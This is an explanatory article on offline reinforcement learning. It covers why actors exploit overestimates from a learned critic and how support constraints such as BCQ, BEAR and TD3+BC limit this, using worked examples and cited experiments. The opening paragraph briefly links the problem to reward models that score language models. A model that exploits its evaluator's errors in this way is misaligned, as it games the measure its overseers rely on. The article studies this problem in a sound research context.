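# Do support constraints stop an actor from exploiting the errors of a learned critic?

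## What are the actor, the critic and the data they learn from?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from rewards. Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Training shifts the actor towards actions the critic scores highly, which works as long as the scores are roughly right. When the training data is a fixed set of recordings, the critic's scores for actions missing from the data are guesses and often wrong, and the actor tends to settle on the ones scored too high. A support constraint is a rule that keeps the actor to actions the data does contain. Researchers developed such rules largely on simulated robots, but a similar problem arises with reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during its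 training.

### Rewards, policies and the Q-function

At any moment the system being controlled, called the environment, is in some state s. For a walking robot, s might consist of the angles and speeds of its joints. The actor takes an action a, the environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′, and the cycle repeats. Each step is recorded as a transition, (s, a, r, s′). In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next reward and state depend only on the current state and action.

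A policy π gives a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state, and the actor is simply the policy in training. Training aims at a high return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it makes early rewards count more than late ones. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

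The Q-function, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy π. Picking the action with the highest true Q-value in each state could improve the policy. The true Q-function is unknown, so the critic Q̂(s,a), usually a neural network, approximates it.

To train the critic, the algorithm needs a number to compare each estimate with. It builds one out of a recorded transition and the critic itself:

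r + γQ̂(s′,π(s′))

This is the Bellman target. It is the reward the action brought plus the discounted value that the critic assigns to the actor's choice in the next state. If the actor chooses at random, the second term is an average over its choices. Suppose the reward was 1, γ is 0.9, and the critic scores the actor's next action at 7. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. If the critic's current estimate for the recorded action is 6, training moves it up towards 7.3. Errors can grow during training because the second term is the critic's own estimate rather than recorded data.

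Training the actor is simpler than training the critic: it adjusts π to raise Q̂(s,π(s)) in the recorded states. When there are only a few possible actions, the algorithm can compare their scores and pick the highest, as plain Q-learning does, so it needs no separate actor. A robot arm with continuously variable torques has too many possible actions to list, so actor-critic methods train a second network to produce a high-scoring one. Both approaches favor the action that maximizes Q̂, wherever that maximum lies.

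### A fixed record and no experiments

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the latest version of the actor keeps acting in the environment, and its experience is added to the data. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives a static dataset of transitions and has no contact with the environment until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the standard tutorial on the subject, gives medical treatment as an example. The data are the treatment histories of real patients, the actions are what their physicians prescribed, and a half-trained policy can't be tested on patients.

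The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy, β. In the medical case, β is the physicians' prescribing habits, and no one has recorded its probabilities. The algorithm has to infer them from samples of β.

When an actor learns online, it tries the actions that the critic overrates, receives less reward than predicted, and adds the result to the data, which lowers the critic's estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the actor to collect data where data are thin. Offline, the actor collects no new data, so this correction never happens. The paper calls this problem extrapolation error, meaning the error of a learned evaluator on inputs that its training data do not cover.

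The actor is trained to do better than β, so it cannot avoid the difficulty by copying β. It has to act differently, which Levine and colleagues describe as answering "what if" questions from a record of what did happen. The field's usual response has been conservatism, a pessimistic treatment of actions outside the dataset, which *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant design principle.

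### Four actions

An invented example with one state and four actions illustrates the problem. The true values include all later rewards, so we can ignore what happens after this state.

| Action | Behaviour policy β | True value | Critic's estimate | Critic's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0.38 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | 9 | +7 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 15 | +14 |

The behaviour policy's true value is 0.60 × 5 + 0.38 × 7 + 0.02 × 2 = 5.70. The critic's estimate is 0.60 × 5 + 0.38 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 5.84, which is too high by 0.14, or about 2.5 per cent. Anyone who checked the critic against the recorded data would probably accept an error this small. All of it comes from C. The critic's largest error is on D, but β never takes D, so this kind of check cannot reveal it.

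An unconstrained actor picks D, for which the critic predicts 15. The actor gets 1, far less than the 5.70 that the policy that supplied the data gets. The best choice is B, which is worth 7, exactly as the critic predicts.

The data alone do not show that D is bad, because they would be just as likely if D were truly worth 20. Avoiding D removes the risk of choosing a bad action but also gives up the chance of getting 20. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart without a further assumption about how values vary from one action to another.

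### Support and distance from the data

The support of β in a given state is the set of actions to which β gives a probability above zero, here A, B and C. Requiring the actor to stay within this set is a weak constraint, because even an action with a probability of one in a million would qualify, so in practice a support constraint uses a threshold. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the constraint as π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε. The actor may still use C when ε = 0.01, but only A and B when ε = 0.05.

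Support is a property of β, and a dataset reflects it imperfectly. In 100 recorded visits to this state, C would appear twice on average, and there is a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that it would not appear at all. An out-of-distribution action is one that the data contain rarely or never in states like the present one. D plainly qualifies, but C is a borderline case, and how a method classifies it matters a great deal.

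Other constraints measure how far the actor has moved from the behaviour policy. They are based on the density ratio, π(a|s)/β(a|s), which is how many times more often the actor takes an action than the behaviour policy did. An actor that always takes B has a ratio of 1/0.38 = 2.63 for that action, and one that always takes C has a ratio of 1/0.02 = 50.

Two summaries of this ratio recur in the literature. KL divergence is the average, under the actor, of the ratio's natural logarithm. Chi-squared divergence is the average, under the actor, of the ratio minus one. Take an actor that splits its choices evenly between A and B. Its density ratios are 0.5/0.60 = 0.83 and 0.5/0.38 = 1.32. The KL divergence is half of ln 0.83 plus half of ln 1.32, about 0.05, and the chi-squared divergence is half of 0.83 plus half of 1.32, minus one, about 0.07. Both are close to zero because this actor hardly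 differs from β. Actors that commit to a single action look like this:

| The actor always takes | Density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| B | 2.63 | 0.97 | 1.63 |
| C | 50 | 3.91 | 49 |
| D | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Going from B to C multiplies the KL divergence by four and the chi-squared divergence by thirty. The logarithm flattens large ratios, so a penalty based on KL charges comparatively little for a move into thinly covered territory. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared is the better gauge, since its value tracks how well an evaluator fitted on one policy's data carries over to another policy. (They put a factor of one half in front, which changes only the scale.)

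The critic's average absolute error on the actor's choices is at most √((1 + χ²) × MSE), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and MSE is the critic's mean squared error on the behaviour policy's choices. In the example, the MSE is 0.02 × 7² = 0.98. For an actor that always takes B, the limit is √(2.63 × 0.98) = 1.6, and the real error is zero. For one that always takes C, the limit is √(50 × 0.98) = 7, which equals the real error. For one that always takes D, the limit is infinite, so the critic's error on D can be arbitrarily large even if it is accurate on the recorded actions.

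A limit on divergence and a limit on support can allow different actors. *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019) gives the example of a behaviour policy that chooses uniformly at random. If there are four actions, each with probability 0.25, the data cover them equally well, and an actor that always takes the best one runs little risk. Its KL divergence from the behaviour policy is still ln 4 = 1.39, so a tight KL limit would force it to keep choosing partly at random. A support constraint would let it take the best action every time. The weakness of a support constraint is that it ignores frequency above the threshold, so if ε is 0.01, always taking C is as acceptable as always taking B.

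### Goodhart's law

The actor's trouble with D is an example of Goodhart's law, the general name for what happens when someone optimizes a measure in place of the thing it measures. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) set out more formally. The causal mechanism involves interventions that break the link between measure and goal, and the adversarial mechanism involves other agents with their own goals. The other two, regressional and extremal, apply directly to the critic.

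Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If a score equals the true value plus a random error, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Suppose ten actions are each truly worth 5, and a separate coin toss decides whether the critic scores each one at 4 or 6. The critic is unbiased because its errors average out to zero. But the top score is 6 unless all ten tosses give a 4, which happens once in 1,024 trials, so the chosen action is almost always overrated. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly mild when the noise is equal everywhere, as in this example, where the actor's forecast is wrong but it loses no reward.

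Extremal Goodhart is the failure of a score far from the conditions where it was fitted. Selection favours extreme scores, which tend to come from unusual conditions where the earlier relationship between score and goal may no longer hold. Sometimes the relationship changes under those conditions. For example, an anemometer gives wrong readings when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. In other cases, the fitted model was only ever a local approximation, like a straight line fitted to a nearly straight part of a curve.

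D is the most extreme case. If the four actions are settings 1, 2, 3 and 6 on a dial, the critic's estimates for A, B and C lie on a line that rises by 2 per notch and reaches 15 at notch 6. The true values rise from 5 to 7 and then drop. The line fits the two common actions perfectly but is far too high at notch 6, where no recorded outcome could lower it.

C is a different sort of problem because it is a rare action with a poor estimate. The data contain it, but in only two visits out of a hundred, so a couple of lucky outcomes could account for its score of 9. This is closer to the regressional kind of problem, but the noise at C is much larger than at A or B, so selecting the top score now reduces the real reward. Forbidding D makes C's 9 the highest score.

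## How does the actor come to exploit the critic's errors?

Training pushes the actor toward actions that the critic scores highly, whether they score highly because they are good or because the critic overrates them.

### Picking the highest score

The regressional form of Goodhart's law gets stronger as the number of actions grows, because more actions give more chances of a large positive error. If ten actions have the same true value, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average. With 100 actions, it is too high by about 2.5 on average.

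Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this maximization bias as a main cause of failure when Q-learning uses approximators such as neural networks. They showed that, for m actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the Bellman target can be too high by up to γε(m−1)/(m+1). With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this upper limit is 0.81. Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006.

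Errors can cause overestimation without being random or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider m actions that all have true value V. They prove that if the estimates average exactly V across the actions, with a mean squared error C above zero, the highest estimate is at least V + √(C/(m−1)). Because the errors sum to zero without all being zero, at least one must be positive, so the highest estimate is too high. They also fit curves to noise-free samples of the true values of ten actions, and the highest curve lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every sample but made larger errors between samples, so the overestimates grew.

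Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) prove in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that an actor trained by small adjustments doesn't escape the bias, even though it never computes an exact maximum. They compare two versions of the actor after one small update, the first guided by the critic and the second by the true values. The critic's estimate for the first version is at least as high as its estimate for the second, but the first version's true value is no higher than the second's. So unless the critic underestimates the second version, it must overestimate the first or, at best, get it exactly right.

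### Guesses where data are missing

In offline training, the critic's errors are far larger for some actions than for others. Fujimoto and colleagues named this problem extrapolation error in a 2019 paper and traced it to several causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action, or too few examples to show how often each outcome follows it. Training also weights actions by how often they appear in the data, so the critic can stay inaccurate on an action that the actor takes often but the behaviour policy rarely took.

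Ignoring C, suppose the critic's score for D is the true value of 1 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. D's score then beats B's 7 in 27 per cent of cases. With ten unseen actions like D and independent errors, at least one beats B in 96 per cent of cases. A robot with continuously variable torques has infinitely many unseen actions. Neighbouring actions tend to have similar errors, so they aren't independent draws, but the actor still has many places to find an overrated action.

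### How the error spreads to other states

The critic learns partly from its own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. Let b be the amount by which the actor's choice inflates the estimated value of each state, and suppose for simplicity that b is the same everywhere. If the critic starts out with no other errors, the first round of updates uses targets that are too high by γb. The second round starts from those inflated scores and adds b again, so its targets are too high by γ(γb + b) = γb + γ²b. If this continues, the total error approaches

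γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ)

For b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.099/0.01 = 9.9, about a hundred times the original bias. At γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9. Tasks with distant rewards need a γ close to 1, so they accumulate the most bias.

As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping passes on wrong information about which states are better. If every score rose by the same 9.9 instead, the ranking of the actions would not change and the actor would lose nothing. Suppose an earlier action brings no immediate reward and leads to the four-action state. The actor will choose D there, so the target for the earlier action is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. The earlier action's true value under this actor is 0.99, and even a perfect actor could get only 6.93. Even if the data contain the earlier action thousands of times, the critic will overrate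 it almost as badly as D. Plentiful data on an action therefore don't guarantee a good estimate if the target depends on an unseen action one step later.

The limit of 9.9 also assumes that b stays constant. *SMAC* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which overestimates of unseen actions raise the targets, and the higher scores strengthen the actor's preference for those actions. A neural network can make this worse because its scores for similar actions move together. If the score of the unseen action rises by 1.05 whenever the score of the recorded action rises by 1, each round multiplies the error by 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04, and the error grows without limit.

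### What new data would correct

Suppose an actor learns online in the four-action state, each trial moves the critic's score a tenth of the way to the true value, and the actor always takes the action with the top score. It makes thirteen bad choices, nine of D and four of C, before both scores fall below 7, and from then on it takes B. Offline, D's score never comes down, however long training lasts. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still give this lack of correction as a reason why overestimation is so hard to fix offline.

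More data also reduce the ordinary noise. For Q-learning on a simple problem with k actions and noise of size σ, *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound of order σ√(k log k)/√n on the expected overestimation after n episodes. A hundred times as many episodes reduce this bound to a tenth, but n cannot grow when the dataset is fixed.

New data don't fully correct the critic's errors, though, so online learning has a milder form of the same problem. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which picks the highest-scoring action without a separate actor, online on Atari video games. After 200 million frames of play per game, it still overestimated its own results, sometimes vastly, and in the two most extreme cases its game scores dropped when the overestimation began.

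### The Hopper experiments

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Fujimoto and colleagues used it to test deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a leading actor-critic algorithm of the time, whose actor outputs a single action for each state. In three experiments, an offline DDPG agent trained only on data that another DDPG agent had collected.

In the "final buffer" experiment, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, and stored all of its experience. Although this gave the offline agent a large and varied dataset, its value estimates were highly unstable and it performed much worse than the collecting agent.

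In the "imitation" experiment, a fully trained expert supplied a million transitions. The offline agent quickly drifted to actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Copying the expert worked best on these data. A dataset of good actions does not prevent such errors, because it contains few examples of bad actions that could lower the critic's estimates of their value.

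In the "concurrent" experiment, two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing dataset, but only one, the behaving agent, acted. The other, the offline agent, did worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the behaving agent's remained stable.

The concurrent case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, so neither poor data nor a weak algorithm can explain the gap. The agents differed only in their random starting networks and in that the behaving agent chose the actions in the data. The behaving agent tried the actions it overrated, and both agents received the results, but neither tried the actions that only the offline agent overrated. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that even the difference between two untrained policies is enough for extrapolation error to seriously harm the offline agent's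 performance.

The failure also occurs outside robotics and with discrete actions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recorded 10 million transitions of Atari play from one partly trained DQN agent. Many of the algorithms they trained on this data did worse than that agent. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier found that standard algorithms could roughly match online training, but their dataset was the entire 50-million-step history of a learning agent. That history mixes the choices of many successive policies, so it covers far more of the actions that a new actor might favour.

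### One step of improvement or many

Most offline algorithms alternate between estimating the value of the current actor and improving the actor against that estimate. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, asked what happens if this stops after one round. Their one-step method first trains a critic to estimate the value of the behaviour policy β, so its Bellman targets use only actions that β took. It then improves the actor once against this fixed critic. The multi-step version repeats the two phases several times and trains each to convergence. The iterative version alternates single small updates of critic and actor, as most published algorithms do.

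All three versions penalized the actor's KL divergence from β in the same way, and the researchers tuned the penalty's strength separately for each. They used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The "medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

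| Dataset | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One step wins clearly on all the medium data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain this by what they call iterative error exploitation. If the critic makes an error ε(s,a) each time it fits a target, and these errors stay the same from round to round, then

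Q̂^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) + E[ε(s₀,a₀) + γε(s₁,a₁) + γ²ε(s₂,a₂) + …]

where the average is over the states and actions that the actor π would pass through from (s,a). The errors act exactly like extra rewards. Each round of improvement makes the actor better at collecting them, which takes it further from the data, where the errors are larger. The one-step critic adds up errors only along the paths of β, where they are small. The assumption that errors never change is a simplification, but not an unreasonable one, since every round reuses the same data and starts from the previous critic.

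A second experiment separates this effect from the difficulty of evaluating an unfamiliar policy. The researchers took actors from various points of iterative training on HalfCheetah and evaluated each one with a fresh critic, trained from scratch on separate data from the same behaviour policy. The fresh critic's squared error also tended to grow as the actor moved away from β, but unlike the critic used in training, it did not systematically overestimate. The upward bias therefore comes from optimizing the actor against a particular critic's errors.

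More steps can still help, because they spread both errors and true information about rewards through the states, and with broad data the information can outweigh the errors. This is probably why multi-step methods did better on the random data for HalfCheetah and Hopper. When the researchers mixed random and medium data for HalfCheetah, the one-step method did better with surprisingly little medium data.

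Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, tested TD3+BC, which trains the actor to choose actions the critic rates highly while penalizing distance from recorded actions. Across nine D4RL tasks, the average score fell from 66.6 to 41.9 to 19.3 as the weight on the critic rose from the low to the middle to the high range. They then divided the improvement among a chain of four actors, keeping the first close to the data and each later one close to its predecessor. The scores over the same ranges were 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4.

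Although this looks like a case for many steps, it differs from Brandfonbrener's comparison because only the first and most cautious actor in the chain supplies the actions for the Bellman targets, while the last one controls the robot. Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which the later actors stay close to the first one instead of to their predecessors. It did better on some tasks and worse on others, with almost no difference on average. The cautious targets are therefore a plausible source of the improvement, although the experiments don't show that the resulting critic is more accurate.

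### Why two critics are not enough

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), proposed a remedy for maximization bias: keep two critics, let one choose the action and let the other score it. If the first critic chooses an action because of a lucky error, an independent second critic has no reason to share the error. In actor-critic training the two critics are not really independent, because they learn from the same stored data and from each other's estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore introduced clipped double Q-learning in their 2018 paper, which uses the lower of the two scores in the target for both critics:

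r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′,π(s′)), Q̂₂(s′,π(s′)))

This target tends to be too low, which they consider much less harmful than too high. The actor avoids underrated actions, so underestimates don't spread the way overestimates do. Taking the lower score also penalizes actions on which the critics disagree. If the critics' scores for an action vary with a standard deviation of σ, the lower of two is on average 0.56σ below their mean.

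Offline, that penalty is often too small. Suppose many critics score D at 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and all score B at 7. The lowest score for D averages about 13.3 with two critics and 10.4 with ten, so the actor still prefers D. With 500 critics, it averages about 5.9, and the actor prefers B. Even 500 critics don't help if they all extrapolate along the same line and score D at 15. They also don't help with C if its two recorded outcomes happened to be lucky, because every critic learns from the same two outcomes.

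Experiments show a similar pattern. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular online algorithm that uses the lower of two critics' estimates, on 18 D4RL datasets. SAC averaged 16.2, while simple imitation of the data averaged 49.9. Using more critics, with the number tuned for each dataset, raised SAC's average to 84.5. On the medium Hopper data, SAC scored 0.8 with two critics and 100.3 with 500.

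An and colleagues found that so many critics were necessary because their scores tended to rise and fall in the same directions around the recorded actions. As a result, the scores differed too little for actions just outside the data. Training the critics so that these directions differed cut the number needed to under 50 on the Hopper tasks, with an average score of 85.2. Two critics performed well on one dataset, the complete training history of an expert HalfCheetah agent, where they scored 86.8 against 84.5 for the larger ensemble. Like Agarwal's Atari data, this dataset contains attempts by many policies.

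### Taking the critic out of the actor's training

If training against the critic causes the actor's drift, training without the critic should prevent it. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They marked out a region containing about 95 per cent of the actions of a policy trained only to imitate the data. After further training from a common starting point, 6.8 per cent of the imitator's actions fell outside the region, compared with 31.3 per cent for an actor that imitates recorded actions with weights from the critic, and 16.8 per cent for one that directly maximizes the critic's score with a penalty for leaving the data. The critics also tended to rate actions outside the region more highly. This is consistent with the critic causing the drift, but it doesn't establish that those high ratings were wrong.

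The stronger evidence comes from freezing the actor. Lin and colleagues trained an actor purely by imitation, had it propose several actions in each state, and used a separately trained critic to select the one with the highest score. Across 30 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of implicit Q-learning, a widely used offline method, from 47.9 to 68.5 per cent. On a set of puzzle tasks, even a plain Q-learning critic with no built-in safeguards reached 87 per cent, against 28 per cent for the jointly trained original.

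The actor can no longer drift, but choosing among its proposals still means maximizing over noisy scores. On a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes, the success rate rose from 5 per cent with one proposal to 77 per cent with four, then fell to 62 per cent with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to occasional proposals from outside the data, which the critic often overrates and which become more likely as the number of proposals grows.

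## How do methods that restrict the actor to familiar actions work?

Support constraints limit which actions the actor can choose but leave the critic's errors in place. In the four-action example, the critic may still score D at 15, but the actor can't choose D, and D's score no longer enters the Bellman targets of earlier actions. The methods differ in how they identify familiar actions and how freely the actor may choose among them.

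### Batch-constrained Q-learning

When there are few states and actions, an algorithm can store the critic as a table with one entry per state and action. For this case Fujimoto and colleagues, whose Hopper experiments diagnosed the problem, made a single change to ordinary Q-learning. After drawing a transition (s, a, r, s′) from the data, batch-constrained Q-learning updates the table by

Q̂(s,a) ← (1 − η)Q̂(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q̂(s′,a′)]

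where the maximum covers only the actions a′ that the data contain in state s′. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all possible actions. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the entry towards its target.

Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if it takes only recorded actions in every state it reaches. They proved two main results for deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same outcome. The first is that the data give the exact value of a policy, whatever the rewards are, if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. A critic might guess the value of an unrecorded action correctly by luck, but not for every possible reward function.

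The second result requires a coherent batch, in which every state that a transition leads to is also the start of another recorded transition, unless the task ends there. Recording whole episodes ensures this. On a coherent batch, the update rule converges to the best batch-constrained policy if training keeps revisiting every transition and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, and it can do better by joining parts of different episodes. For example, if the agent reaches a doorway quickly in one episode but then gets lost, and reaches it slowly in another but then goes straight to the goal, the method can combine the quick start with the direct finish.

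These guarantees fail when outcomes are random. An actor that learns from a fixed batch is in effect learning in a substitute environment, whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data. If the real environment is deterministic, one record of an action shows its outcome exactly, so the substitute matches the real environment wherever there are data. If outcomes are random, the frequencies only approximate the true probabilities, and an exact match may take infinitely many records.

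Suppose C yields 9 one time in five and 0.25 otherwise, for an average of 2. If the data contain two visits to C, there is a 4 per cent chance that both yielded 9. The table would then score C at 9, and the constraint would allow the actor to choose it. In a task with thousands of states, many such flukes will occur, and taking the maximum selects them.

### Replacing the table with neural networks

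A robot with continuously variable torques almost never repeats an action exactly, so a rule that allowed only recorded actions would exclude nearly everything. The deep version of the method, BCQ, instead allows actions that resemble those recorded in similar states. It chooses an action in four steps:

1. A generative model trained to imitate the data proposes n actions for the current state.
2. A perturbation network shifts each proposal by at most Φ, in a direction that should raise the critic's score.
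3. The critic scores the shifted proposals.
4. The actor takes the one with the highest score.

The generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, its encoder compresses each recorded action into a short code, and its decoder reconstructs the action from the code and the state. The decoder can then take a state and a random code and produce a new action similar to the recorded ones.

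BCQ also uses this procedure to propose actions a₁, …, aₙ for the next state in the Bellman target. It trains two critics, both on the target

r + γ maxᵢ [w min(Q̂₁, Q̂₂) + (1 − w) max(Q̂₁, Q̂₂)]

where both critics score the pair (s′, aᵢ). If they give an action 5 and 9, and w is 0.75, the action counts as 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 9 = 6. Setting w to 1 gives clipped double Q-learning, which uses only the lower score.

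With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the data. As n grows without limit and Φ expands to the full range of actions, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning. The two settings therefore control how far the actor can depart from the data to get a high score.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the final buffer, concurrent and imitation tasks described earlier, and on a fourth task with imperfect demonstrations, in which an expert supplied 100,000 transitions but acted at random 30 per cent of the time and with heavy noise otherwise. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four tasks with the same settings. It also outperformed every other method they tried, except on the imitation task, where direct copying was best. Its value estimates stayed stable, unlike those of unconstrained DDPG.

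Further tests showed that this success depended on a tight constraint. On the imitation task, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable as Φ grew. Slightly different settings also caused occasional failures on the concurrent HalfCheetah task after 750,000 or more training steps, possibly because the generative model had begun to propose unfamiliar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried replacing the generative model with an actor trained to choose actions on which four or ten critics agreed. The value estimates were stable, but the actor did not keep to the expert's actions.

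### More samples mean more optimization

With Φ = 0, BCQ draws n samples from an imitation of β and keeps the one with the highest score, which is best-of-n sampling. In the four-action example with a perfect imitation, the actor takes C whenever at least one sample is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It takes A only if every sample is A, with probability 0.6ⁿ, and B in all other cases. The expected true value is therefore 2 + 5 × 0.98ⁿ − 2 × 0.6ⁿ.

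| Samples n | Chance of taking C | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.70 | 5.84 |
| 4 | 8% | 6.35 | 6.90 |
| 16 | 28% | 5.62 | 7.55 |
| 100 | 87% | 2.66 | 8.73 |

At first, extra samples help because they replace A with B. The true value peaks at 6.36 with five samples. From 15 samples on, it is below 5.70, the value the behaviour policy achieves without a critic. The critic's estimate keeps rising with more samples, so anyone who relied on it to choose the number of samples would keep adding more.

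The imitation never proposes D, so the whole decline comes from C, an action inside the support. A real generative model would add its own errors. If it gave D a probability of only 0.001, D would appear in about 1 per cent of sets of ten samples and almost 10 per cent of sets of 100, and the critic would choose it whenever it appeared.

The number of samples also limits the density ratio. The actor can choose an action only if it is among the n samples, so it takes that action at most n times as often as the behaviour policy β does. With four samples, the ratio for C is 0.078/0.02 = 3.9. This limit also applies to good actions, so the actor will almost never take one that β takes once in a million visits.

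### Matching the data's frequencies or only its support

Kumar and colleagues objected that BCQ also keeps the actor close to the behaviour policy's frequencies, which is a handicap when β acts almost at random. The strength of this objection depends on n, the number of actions sampled. With four equally likely actions, ten samples include the best one 94 per cent of the time. But for a robot with many joints, ten random sets of torques will rarely include anything near the best combination, and a small Φ doesn't allow a large enough correction.

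Their alternative, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), aims to restrict only the support. Its actor maximizes the lowest score from several critics while keeping the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its actions and the recorded ones below a limit. MMD adds the average similarity between actions within each of two batches and subtracts twice the average similarity between actions from different batches, so it needs only samples and no estimate of β's probabilities. Kumar and colleagues found that, with only a few samples per batch, MMD depends little on how often each action occurs within the support, so they used it as a rough test of whether the actor's actions stay within the support.

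"Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction" compares BEAR with BCQ and with TD3, an unconstrained algorithm, on simulated robots. On data from a partly trained policy, BEAR did much better than both, while BCQ often did about as well as simple imitation. On data from a random policy, BCQ did poorly, but BEAR and often TD3 did well, since random data leave few actions unfamiliar. On near-optimal data, BEAR and BCQ did well and TD3 failed. Replacing MMD with KL divergence made BEAR worse on the partly trained policy's data, even after careful tuning.

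*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) casts doubt on the apparent advantage of a support constraint in these results. Wu et al. built a common framework, BRAC, that let them change one part of a method at a time. BEAR enforces its limit through a penalty whose weight rises whenever MMD is above the limit. In their runs with the recommended limit, the weight kept rising throughout training, which means the actor almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty for differing from the data, and a fixed penalty worked slightly better.

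BRAC can subtract the penalty from the actor's objective alone or from the critic's targets as well, so that the critic also assigns lower values to actions that lead to states where the actor will stray from the data. BRAC also allows different measures of distance, but according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tests of KL divergence, MMD and Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another) found no consistent winner. BEAR's good results are therefore weak evidence that matching support is better than matching frequencies.

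### A penalty in one line

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance over another, and chose a very simple one. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the actor to maximize

c Q̂(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

averaged over recorded states and actions. The weight c sets the critic's influence, and the second term pulls the actor's choice towards the recorded action a. They also rescaled the state measurements to a common range. With these two changes to TD3, they matched the leading methods on D4RL in less than half the running time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline.

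In the dial version of the four-action example, suppose the dial can also stop between its settings, and the critic's score at position x is 3 + 2x. The recorded positions average 0.60 × 1 + 0.38 × 2 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.42, and the penalized objective is highest at x = 1.42 + c, where c is the weight. A weight of 0.58 moves the actor to B, 1.58 moves it to C, and 4.58 moves it to D. The penalty grows smoothly with distance and doesn't jump at the edge of the support, so it keeps the actor within the support only if c is small enough relative to the critic's slope.

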